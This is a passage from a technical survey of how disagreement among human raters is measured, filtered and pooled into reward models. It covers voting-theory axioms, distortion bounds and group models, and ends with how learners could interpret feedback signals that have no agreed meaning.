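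The figures also overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed about which responses were better. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the responses in the same order. Rater A's average score was about half a point higher than Rater C's across all the criteria and 1.7 points higher on boundaries. A constant difference in strictness would not affect pairwise comparisons. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so nobody knows how consistently each of them would have scored the same response. But the interviews give good reason to think that much of the disagreement was not random.

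### Disagreement between people who accept both answers

A forced choice can make raters look more divided than they are. A family asked to choose between two restaurants may split evenly even though everyone would happily eat at either.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the forced choice by asking Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Participants could accept any number of them, including all or none. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, and three people judged the answers to each one. The final dataset had 20 participants and 107 prompts.

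For 79% of the prompts, more than one answer had the support of at least two of the three people. A dataset that kept only the most popular answer would lose the others. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence for shared cultural perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged (625 of 963). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that were each accepted by at least two people. The result therefore shows that people were willing to accept several answers, as the instructions allowed, but not that they accepted them for the same reasons. Some of their written explanations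 do suggest coherent reasons. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they accepted one answer that gave practical advice and another that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

### What a 60–40 split means

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a song, one that quotes its swear words in full and one that replaces them with asterisks. Sixty raters prefer the answer with asterisks. The developer's conclusion should depend on which of Coyne's three roles the raters were meant to play.

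If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, a split over swearing is noise, because the designers have one policy and some raters, possibly the majority, have predicted it wrongly. The designers can then reasonably test raters against their own answers and drop those who often differ. OpenAI's 2022 work largely took this approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their judgements to select raters.

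If raters provide evidence about what the public finds offensive, their disagreement may itself be the finding. A developer who recorded only that most raters preferred the asterisks would make a divided public look united. For this purpose, the raters should be representative, and removing those in the minority would bias the result.

Evidence about facts works differently from evidence about preferences. If 60 of 100 doctors say a dose is safe and 40 say it isn't, one group is wrong. Asking more people can help if each is more likely than not to be right and they make their mistakes independently. When each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Asking more doctors won't help if they all learned from the same faulty textbook.

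If raters have authority to decide how the chatbot behaves, the 40 haven't made a mistake by disagreeing with the 60. The developer needs a fair way to settle the disagreement, as a legislature does. Majority rule is the default, and Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. A group that lost every vote about swearing, religion and politics could reasonably ask for a different rule. Coyne adds that raters can have this authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

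Agreement statistics are useful for checking raters who extend the designers' judgement or report facts, but low agreement is not a defect in an opinion poll or a vote. Coyne would choose the raters' role to suit the question. Raters could provide evidence about a medication dose, extend the designers' judgement about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and have the authority to decide whether the chatbot takes sides in political controversies.

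Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI asked its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suggests that instructions like this may partly explain low agreement, because raters in the same project may take different roles. This seems plausible, but Coyne didn't test it.

### Filtering out disagreement or keeping it

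The case for filtering is strongest when a question has one right answer. Kraus and Kroll point out that if raters count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different numbers, somebody has made a mistake and the developer should correct it. They treat disagreement as information when a task draws on people's beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language. Even then, some disagreement will come from tiredness or unclear instructions, so keeping every label isn't ideal either.

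Filtering out disagreements always raises measured agreement, so it makes a dataset look more reliable whether or not it improves the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the weighted kappa of their comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72 by dropping the items with the largest disagreements, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. A better test of quality is whether the filtered data train a better model. In OpenAI's work on summaries, leaving out raters with poorer agreement rates did not help.

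Filtering can also replace raters' views with researchers' views. For *Safe RLHF*, researchers checked at least 10% of each batch of judgements and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the judgements they checked. *Safe RLHF* warns that aiming for complete agreement could introduce the researchers' biases.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels mean anything to people outside the project. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose designers concentrated on getting raters to agree. They did, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Similarly, when Dsouza and Kovatchev used small language models to label their data, most pairs of models had weighted kappas above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people.

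In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue more broadly that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the variety of human values, even when preserving it doesn't improve a model's performance. They accept that developers should still remove errors, such as misclicks, and that errors are hard to tell apart from legitimate disagreement. When a decision must have one outcome, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions.

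Developers who only want raters to apply company policy are unlikely to be persuaded by the argument from values, but they still have a practical reason to keep individual verdicts. With only the majority verdicts, they can't tell whether one careless rater caused most of the disagreement or half the raters misunderstood the criterion. HelpSteer2 originally published only average scores and left out items with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues needed the individual scores to study why the raters disagreed, and released those scores with the support of the dataset's creators. To find careless raters, developers can test whether each rater gives the same verdict when shown the same item again, which doesn't penalise anyone for holding a minority view.

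## What a reward model learns from conflicting judgements

If a developer keeps raters' conflicting judgements, standard training pools all the comparisons and fits a single score to each answer. The answer with the top score can then be one that a clear majority of raters rank below another answer, even if every rater is careful and consistent.

### Sixty raters and forty raters

Suppose 100 raters compare three goldfish poems. Poem A is all jokes, B rhymes and has one joke, and C rhymes and has none. Sixty raters love jokes, so they rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40 like one joke but not a whole poem of them, so they rank B first, C second and A third.

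If every rater judges every pair, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. A's average win rate is 0.6, B's is 0.7 (the average of 0.4 and 1) and C's is 0.2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of about 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0, so it ranks B first even though a majority prefers A to both B and C.

With only two answers, the fit can match any split by choosing the right gap. Three answers have three splits, but once two of the gaps are fixed, so is the last one. To match both of A's 60–40 wins, A would have to lead B and C by 0.41 each. B and C would then have equal scores, even though every rater prefers B to C. The fit settles for getting all three splits somewhat wrong:

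| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The winner also depends on which pairs the developer collects, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. If half of all comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, A and B get the same score. If 80% are between A and B, A scores 1.54 and B scores 1.25. B leads in the original data because it easily beats C, a poem that nobody ranks first.

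Near-duplicates can change the winner in the same way. If three lightly reworded copies of A are added, raters split evenly between the versions, and every pair is collected equally often, A's average win rate becomes 0.54 and B's becomes 0.52, so A comes first. This is a practical worry because language models often produce several versions of one answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

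### Hidden context and the Borda count

The reward model in this example has no data on which raters love jokes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as her taste, her mood or the criterion she had in mind.

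They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, the fit ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Dividing by the maximum of 200 gives the average win rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

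Halpern and colleagues prove that the model's scores must put the answers in the same order as their observed win rates. Raising an answer's score reduces the loss on the comparisons it won and increases the loss on those it lost. The two effects balance when the model's predicted average win rate for that answer equals the observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

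Hidden context does no harm if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward model then still ranks answers by their average value to raters. A rater's passing moods might add noise of this kind. But hidden context can also favour particular answers. In one of their examples, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never hear about money they need.

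A comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. The 60 joke-lovers might value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other 40 value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6. But if the 60 value B at 0.1, and the 40 value B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, A still averages 0.6 and B averages 0.14. Raters who always pick what they value more would make the same choices in both cases.

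Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If 21 of the 60 joke-lovers claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall just below 0.6 and A would come first. They would need a rough idea of how everyone else was voting, which paid raters seldom have, but an organised group of users might manage it.

Reinforcement learning can amplify B's narrow lead, just as it can amplify a mild preference for agreement. If B leads A by 0.31, training at strength 10 multiplies the odds of B over A by more than 20. A policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about 95% of the time, so people who like jokes would rarely see the response they prefer.

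### Majorities that go in a circle

In the 60–40 example, the fit departs from the majority ranking of A, then B, then C, but sometimes there is no majority ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

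Each answer wins half its comparisons on average, so the fitted model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The scores would be the same if people had no preference among the answers.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies raters who are equally likely to rank the answers in any order. With three answers, the chance of a cycle stays above a fixed level no matter how many raters there are. As the number of answers grows, a cycle among some of them becomes almost certain. Cycles are probably rarer in practice because real raters share many tastes, but a developer who fits only scores will not notice them.

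### Tests from the theory of voting

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences into decisions, judges voting rules by whether they meet certain requirements, called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, it must get the higher score.
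- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must produce that ranking.

The 60–40 fit passes the first test because it scores B above C, but it fails the second because it also scores B above A. When a reward model can give each answer any score, Pareto optimality always holds. But a real reward model has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it calculates scores from features that answers share. Ge and colleagues prove that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley-Terry fit can fail both tests.

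A fitted reward model can overrule a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how with an example that needs only one rater, who cares mostly about accuracy and a little about warmth. She compares a very warm answer, a plain one, and one that is very slightly colder but very slightly more accurate than the plain one. She likes the warm answer best and the plain one least. If the model has a limited amount of weight to divide between the two features, it puts nearly all of it on warmth, which accounts for the two big differences between the very warm answer and the others. It then ranks the plain answer above the slightly more accurate one, reversing her preference.

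With many raters, disagreement limits the weights even if nobody sets a limit, because a larger gap in reward increases the loss on every comparison that goes the other way. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They prove that weighted sums guarantee Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but majority consistency can fail even then. The proofs show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

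Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that passes both tests, as long as the model's features can express each rater's own ranking. It is based on the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that the features can express each rater's ranking. They let each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum, then look for weights that need little deviation and break few of the raters' unanimous or majority preferences. Only the weights can be used to score new answers. On a dataset of deliberations with each rater's own labels, these weights broke 16% fewer such preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit did, so most of the violations remained.

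### How much value can be lost

Axioms don't measure how much users lose when a rule fails. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, do so with a ratio that they call distortion:

distortion = average value of the best available policy / average value of the trained policy

They take the worst case over all possible groups of users. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of her own, with reliability β. With one comparison per user, however many users there are, no method can guarantee a distortion below

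(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If 1% of the time a user picks the answer she values least over the one she values most, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so the best guarantee is about 43% of the achievable value.

In the proof, a small minority gets a value of 1 from one answer and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a small value from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, so no method can tell from the data which answer has the highest average value. Asking each person for more than one comparison could help, because their choices would then give some evidence of which group they belong to.

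If the policy is free to choose any answer, the guarantee for RLHF is worse than 2.34 but no worse than about 5.5. Under the usual limit on drifting from the starting policy, the worst case grows exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the policy rarely writes, because the fit is then least accurate on the pairs that matter most for the policy. If developers choose the pairs unevenly enough, the worst case has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena used the same kind of fit to rank chatbots and deliberately collected more comparisons of new and highly ranked models.

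Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit on drift. Developers train a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of raters would prefer the first, rather than to give each answer a single score. They then look for a policy whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time against any other policy's, usually by training the policy against versions of itself. In the three-way cycle, this policy writes each answer a third of the time.

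In the 60–40 example, however, Nash learning always chooses A because A beats both alternatives, so forty raters get their last choice. If the joke-lovers like B almost as much as A, ordinary pooling serves people better on average. Nash learning has the better worst case, but it can do worse than pooling for a particular group of raters.

### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. For example, it could give A a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, while B always scores 2 and C always scores 1. If it draws a score for each answer in a pair and picks the one with the higher score, it reproduces all three of the raters' splits exactly.

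A developer then has to decide how to use the range. Averages are unreliable, because A's high score could be 10 instead of 3 without changing any prediction. A cautious developer might rank answers by the low end of their range, which favours B because A sometimes scores 0.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and was judged by the low end of that range, did so for 13.4%. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A model trained on the harmlessness labels alone preferred the harmful answer for only 3.7% of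 the trick prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that gives a probability for each possible rating, and reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models. But on PPE Preference, a benchmark built from users' own choices, an existing Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3 and the best version of the new model scored 65.3. These benchmarks test whether a model picks the winning answer, so they don't show whether the range of ratings it predicts matches real disagreement.

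### Separate models for groups and individuals

If the developer can tell the two kinds of rater apart, she can train a reward model on each group's choices. One model ranks poem A first and the other ranks poem B first. The chatbot can then use the model that suits the user, show both poems, or write each one for a share of users. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices. Other methods model each user individually. Few users make enough choices to train a separate reward model, so these methods learn a common set of reward components and estimate how much weight each user puts on them. A chatbot tuned this closely to its user may reinforce what that user already believes.

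A user can belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of membership, and most combinations would have too little data to train a separate model. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) keep one policy per group, combine the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and update each of those policies from the user's single comparison. They prove that every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and a better one if the group's members agree on a favourite.

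They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure the results. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group received roughly 93% of the value of its best single policy, compared with 78% under Nash learning. Rating coffees is very different from judging open-ended conversation. The method also requires the system to know each user's groups during both training and use, and small groups need more data before their guarantee is meaningful.

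### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to train the policy to maximise the average score of whichever group has the lowest average. Suppose a first choice scores 2, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. If the policy always writes A, the lowest average is 0, among the 40 raters. If it always writes B, the lowest is 1, among the 60. The lowest average is highest when the policy writes A a third of the time and B the rest, which gives both groups 1.33.

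This calculation assumes that 2 points for one group are worth as much as 2 points for the other, which comparisons can't establish. It also ignores group size, so the result would be the same if only one rater disliked jokes. Ignoring group size may be right when the minority needs to know about a grant. It is harder to defend when the minority merely has extreme tastes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

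### Training on the size of the split

A developer can also keep a single score but tell the model how divided people are. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, calculate a margin from several judgements of the same pair:

margin = |votes for one answer − half of all votes| / half of all votes

A 6–4 split gives a margin of 0.2 and a unanimous verdict gives 1, so training requires a larger gap in scores when the judgements agree more. For 150 pairs, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. With these margins, the correlation between the model's predictions and the estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers, but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on pairs from one dataset, WebGPT. The test was small, and the judgements behind the margins came from a language model, so they may not vary in the way people's judgements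 do.

The method costs little because it needs no new raters, but it still has the limits of a single score. In the 60–40 example, B still comes first because its unanimous win over C gets the largest margin.

### B as a compromise

A defender of pooling can say B is the right answer because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda counts favour answers with broad support over answers that divide people. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that must give millions of users the same answer. Critics of the Borda count reply that it rewards blandness, and that a chatbot trained this way might never write a poem anybody loves.

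The more serious objection is that nobody chose this rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss function a "hidden ballot". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that RLHF settles disagreements between raters only implicitly and seldom uses methods from social choice.

The defence is also weaker than it seems, because pooling produces the compromise only under certain conditions. A wins if most of the comparisons are between A and B. It also wins if the developer reduces each pair to its majority verdict before training, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do. A developer who wants compromises would have to control both choices, and one who has never thought about them may get either poem. These conditions don't matter if raters are only standing in for the developer.

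### When the inputs are not preferences

All these methods assume that a rater's choice reflects what she values. But A's 60–40 lead over B could come from 60 raters who prefer A and 40 who prefer B, or from 20 who prefer A and 80 who have no opinion and pick at random. Nash learning would choose A in either case. A model that predicts ranges could show raters as divided when most of them have no opinion.

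Siththaranjan and colleagues treat careless choices, different readings of a criterion and different values all as hidden context. This helps detect when something is missing from the data, but each cause needs a different remedy. If raters had only read "helpful" in different ways, training separate reward models would permanently split users into two groups because of a badly worded question.

A reward model can also learn a mistake that all the raters share. If all 100 raters preferred B to C only because they mistook length for care, Pareto optimality would still require the model to rank B above C.

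## Whether feedback can be understood without an agreed code

Every method for pooling judgements starts from a record of which answer won. That record exists because a developer decided in advance which button means "better". If nobody had decided this, the learner would receive only presses of a left and a right button and would have to work out what they meant. We could try correcting it whenever it misread a press, but a correction is also feedback, so the learner would first have to know what the correction meant.

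### The regress

Researchers who study the origins of language face the same regress when they ask how people without a shared language could have agreed on their first words. In many of their models, a speaker makes a sound, a listener guesses its meaning, and the speaker shows, for example by pointing, whether the guess was right. Both repeat whatever worked. In *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, Blythe and Fisch (2025) object that a speaker who can point at what she means can already communicate it, so the new word only duplicates the pointing. They call this a signal redundancy paradox.

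Animal alarm calls may be an exception to this problem. Vervet monkeys have different calls for different predators, and a monkey that reacts wrongly to a call may die. Blythe and Fisch reply that an attack communicates failure at least as forcefully as pointing does, so the paradox applies here too. This reply is weaker than their main argument, because a leopard's attack affects the monkey without any convention. But a learner that writes a bad poem suffers no such consequence and has only people's signals to learn from.

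The paradox is less severe for preference judgements than for words. A language needs signals for a great many meanings, whereas a comparison needs only two, one for each answer being better. The rater can also read both answers, so she doesn't have to guess what the learner did. The only question left from the regress is which signal means "better".

Blythe and Fisch's own solution removes feedback. In their model, people meet in pairs. The speaker picks a topic and a signal that she remembers others using for it. The listener chooses an interpretation based on how likely each topic seemed beforehand and how often he has linked it to the signal. He never finds out whether he was right, but he assumes he was and remembers the link for the next time he speaks.

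Two things replace feedback here. One is predictable behaviour, since people learn which signals others use and then use the same ones. The other is that speaker and listener already have similar expectations about the topic. If a pot boils over and somebody shouts an unfamiliar word, everyone in the kitchen will probably connect the word with the pot. Blythe and Fisch attribute this to shared intentionality, the human capacity to attend to things together. In a large population, a code emerges from random signalling if

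λα < C × (1 − V) × (A − (1 − V) / (1 + V))

where

- A is how well the speaker's and listener's expectations match, with 1 for a perfect match;
- C is how much the likely topics change from one occasion to the next, from 0 to 1;
- V is how much people differ in the signals they use, from 0 to 1;
- λ is how quickly people forget;
- α is how much variation in signals they expect for each meaning.

In the simulations, λ was 0.01 and α was typically 0.05, so the left side was typically 0.0005. If C is 0.05 and V is 0.1, the right side is 0.008 when expectations match perfectly, and a code emerges. If A falls to 0.8, the right side is negative and no code emerges. If everybody signals exactly the same way, V is 0 and A would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

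Surprisingly, a common code depends on people being different. Suppose two signals can express the same meaning, and one person uses the first signal 70% of the time while another uses it 50% of the time. Each moves towards the other's habit, but at a different speed. In the model, the first person's use of the signal falls at a rate of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021, while the second person's rises at 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Average use therefore rises, so a signal that happened to be slightly more common becomes even more common.

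In this model, feedback turns random signalling into a code only if there are fewer than 1/(λα) meanings (2,000 with the values above). With more meanings, early guesses are almost always wrong and leave few successes to build on. This limit doesn't matter for a learner that has to tell only two meanings apart, but the other result does, because the model avoids the regress only by assuming that people expect similar topics before anyone has said anything.

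### A vault with blank buttons

A machine can also learn what one person's signals mean if it knows enough about what she might want. In *The Open Vault Challenge*, Grizou (2019) presents a vault that opens with a four-digit code. The screen colours some of the digits from 0 to 9 yellow and the rest grey, and the user presses a button to say which colour her digit has. In the easy version the buttons are yellow and grey, and the machine finds the digit by elimination. In the hard version the buttons are blank, and the user decides privately what each one means.

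For each digit, the machine works out what the buttons would have to mean if the user had that digit in mind. Suppose her digit is 3, and she has decided that the left button means yellow and the right one grey. The table shows the colours of three of the ten digits over four rounds.

| Round | Button pressed | Colour of 3 | Colour of 5 | Colour of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Yellow | Yellow | Grey |
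| 2 | Right | Grey | Yellow | Yellow |
| 3 | Left | Yellow | Grey | Grey |
| 4 | Left | Yellow | Grey | Yellow |

If her digit were 5, the left button would have meant yellow in the first round and grey in the third, so the machine can rule out 5. It needs a fourth round to rule out 8. In the first three rounds, 8 always has the opposite colour to 3, so the presses also fit a user who is thinking of 8 and has given the buttons the opposite meanings. In the fourth round, both digits are yellow and she presses left again. If her digit were 8, left would now mean yellow after meaning grey before, so the machine can rule out 8 too.

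A wrong digit remains possible only if its colour always matches the right digit's or always differs from it. The machine chooses the colours, so it can prevent both. Once it has found the digit, it can also work out the code from what each button must have meant.

Not knowing the code adds only one press to the maximum the machine needs. With labelled buttons, it can find one digit out of ten in at most four presses by splitting the remaining digits as evenly as possible each time. With two blank buttons, one for each colour, it needs at most five. The first press gives no information about the digit, but it leaves only one possible code for each digit, such as "left means yellow" if the digit is 3. The machine can then eliminate digits as it would with labelled buttons. The remaining three digits of the vault's code take no more than four presses each.

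All this assumes that the user never makes a mistake and that a press of the left button always looks the same. Spoken words and brain signals vary each time, so Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, measure consistency statistically. For each possible task, they label every signal with the meaning it would have if that task were the right one. They then train a classifier on all the signals but one and test whether it predicts the label of the one left out. The labels should be easier to predict for the right task, because the user made similar signals when she meant the same thing.

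Their method also has to choose informative actions. In one of their examples, a robot in a T-shaped maze knows that the user wants it to reach one end of the crossbar, but not which end. She gives one signal for "correct" and another for "incorrect". If the robot only moves left and right along the crossbar, it can't tell a user who wants the left end from one who wants the right end and uses the signals the other way round. Moving up the stem is correct whichever end she wants, so her reaction to that move reveals the code but not the target, and the robot also has to move along the crossbar to find out which end she wants.

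The method works outside simulations. In *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou describes a robot arm whose user could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (2015), Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues had eight people steer a device across a grid with their brain signals. Such systems normally need a calibration session, in which the user follows instructions so that the machine can learn what each signal means, but these eight people could use the device from the start. In one example on Grizou's page, the system found the first target after 85 moves, compared with perhaps 400 for calibration alone.

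People can solve such problems too. The Flowers Team, a robotics lab in Bordeaux, studied pairs in which an architect guided a builder using only symbols with no prior meaning. Participants often thought the game was impossible, but they succeeded. One pair that Grizou describes had to start over after about four minutes and finished the object after 19.

A robot can learn what a signal means more easily if it already understands another one. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) taught a robot what gestures meant while it learned a task. The robot already had a reward function or feedback it could interpret, so it could learn that a gesture meant "turn left" by tracking how well each action worked after the gesture. This is a good way to extend a code, but it doesn't explain how a learner gets its first one.

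### Learning what pleases someone

The vault works because there are only ten digits to consider, but nobody can list everything a user might want from a chatbot. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) ask whether a learner could manage without such a list.

One of their examples is a smart speaker whose user has her own ways of showing pleasure and annoyance. Suppose she whistles when she likes a response and groans when she doesn't. The speaker hears a request, gives one of a fixed number of responses and records the sound that follows. It has to learn a policy and also a decoder, which turns each sound into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether she was pleased. It never finds out directly whether she was. Xie and colleagues prove that it can learn both under three assumptions:

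- The feedback carries information about whether the user is pleased.
- Once we know whether she is pleased, the feedback doesn't depend on the request or the response. She doesn't have one whistle for jazz and another for the weather.
- Random responses usually displease her.

The proof is short. Let p be the probability that a policy pleases her and q the probability that random responses do. Let g be the decoder's average output when she is pleased and h its average output when she isn't. The policy's average decoded score is then p × g + (1 − p) × h, and the score for random responses is q × g + (1 − q) × h. Subtracting one from the other gives

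decoded gain = (p − q) × (g − h)

The first factor is the true gain, which is how much better the policy is than random responses. The second is the quality of the decoder. The speaker looks for the policy and decoder that maximize the product of these two factors. It has to subtract the score for random responses, because otherwise a decoder that always outputs 1 would get a perfect score with any policy. With the subtraction, such a decoder has a quality of 0.

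The second assumption separates the two factors. It makes g and h the same for every policy, so a decoder that sometimes misreads a whistle does so equally often for all of them. Policies then keep their correct order, at least among those that do better than random.

But the product is also positive when both factors are negative. The speaker could read groans as approval and then choose responses that make her groan. The third assumption rules this out. If one response to each request is right and the rest are wrong, the best possible values are these:

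| Possible responses | Decoder correct, policy always right | Decoder reversed, policy always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ten responses to choose from, random choice is usually wrong, so a speaker that always pleases the user does much better than random, while one that always displeases her does only slightly worse. With two, random choice is right half the time, so a speaker can do as much worse than random as better. In that case, a speaker that always pleases a user who whistles with pleasure hears exactly the same sounds as one that always displeases a user who whistles with annoyance.

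Xie and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed what it was. It then received a picture of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it what those pictures meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it recognised 82.2% of new digits. A learner that received an explicit reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one that received the correct answers reached 90.6%. The first two results varied by more than four points between runs, so not knowing the code made little difference here.

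In that experiment, the learner could have sorted the feedback pictures into two piles and treated the smaller one as approval, since random guesses usually fail. This shortcut doesn't work in general. Suppose a right guess produces a picture of a 7, and a wrong guess produces a picture of any other digit, chosen at random. One guess in ten is right, so each digit appears a tenth of the time. Each digit would be just as frequent if 4 were the sign of success. To find out which digit means success, the learner has to consider what it did before each picture appeared.

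### When feedback also contains the action

The assumption that feedback depends only on whether the user is pleased often fails. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who imagines a number while a computer guesses it from brain scans and displays the guess. The next scan reflects both the number on the screen and the person's reaction to it.

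Their newer method lets the feedback depend on the action but still not on the rest of the situation. For each action, it trains two predictors of success, one from the situation and one from the feedback. Training brings the two predictions closer together when the situation and feedback come from the same occasion, and pushes them apart when they come from different occasions. This sorts each action's outcomes into two kinds but doesn't show which kind is success.

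No amount of data can show a learner whether a signal means success or failure. For every world in which the signal follows success, there is a mirror-image world in which it follows failure and every right action is wrong, and the learner would observe exactly the same things in both. To tell the two worlds apart, the learner needs a baseline, a way of behaving that somebody already knows to be mostly good or mostly bad for each action. If the decoder rates a baseline known to be bad above 50%, the learner reverses the decoder.

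In simulated brain scans with three possible numbers, the new method identified the right number 89% of the time with little noise and 64% with the most noise. The old method stayed at about 33%, which is chance. The researchers also turned 271 ordinary classification datasets into tasks of this kind. On these, the new method averaged 36% accuracy, compared with 16% for the old one and 58% for a learner given explicit rewards. Always giving the same answer scored 25%, so a learner that wrongly assumes its feedback doesn't depend on the action can do worse than one that doesn't learn at all. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method reached 50%, much closer to the 58% for explicit rewards.

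Even this method can't work if the feedback only repeats the situation and the action. A user who answers every response by reading her request and the response aloud gives the learner no new information.

### Which way up a comparison goes

A comparison has a mirror image too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing every score has the same effect as swapping "better" and "worse":

P(A preferred to B, with scores r) = P(B preferred to A, with scores −r)

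If raters press the button for the joking goldfish poem 75 times out of 100, the best fit puts it 1.10 ahead. If a press marks the worse poem, the best fit puts it 1.10 behind, with exactly the same loss. Both readings would fit equally well even with a million comparisons of a million different answers, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a press marks the better or the worse answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's rater, who hates jokes but reliably picks them, creates a similar ambiguity, but here the rater chooses sensibly and only the meaning of the press is in doubt.

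Grizou's method doesn't help because it requires that no two hypotheses always give opposite labels. A reward model that can represent a set of scores can normally represent the reversed set too, by changing the sign of the weights in its final layer, so every hypothesis about what raters want has an opposite.

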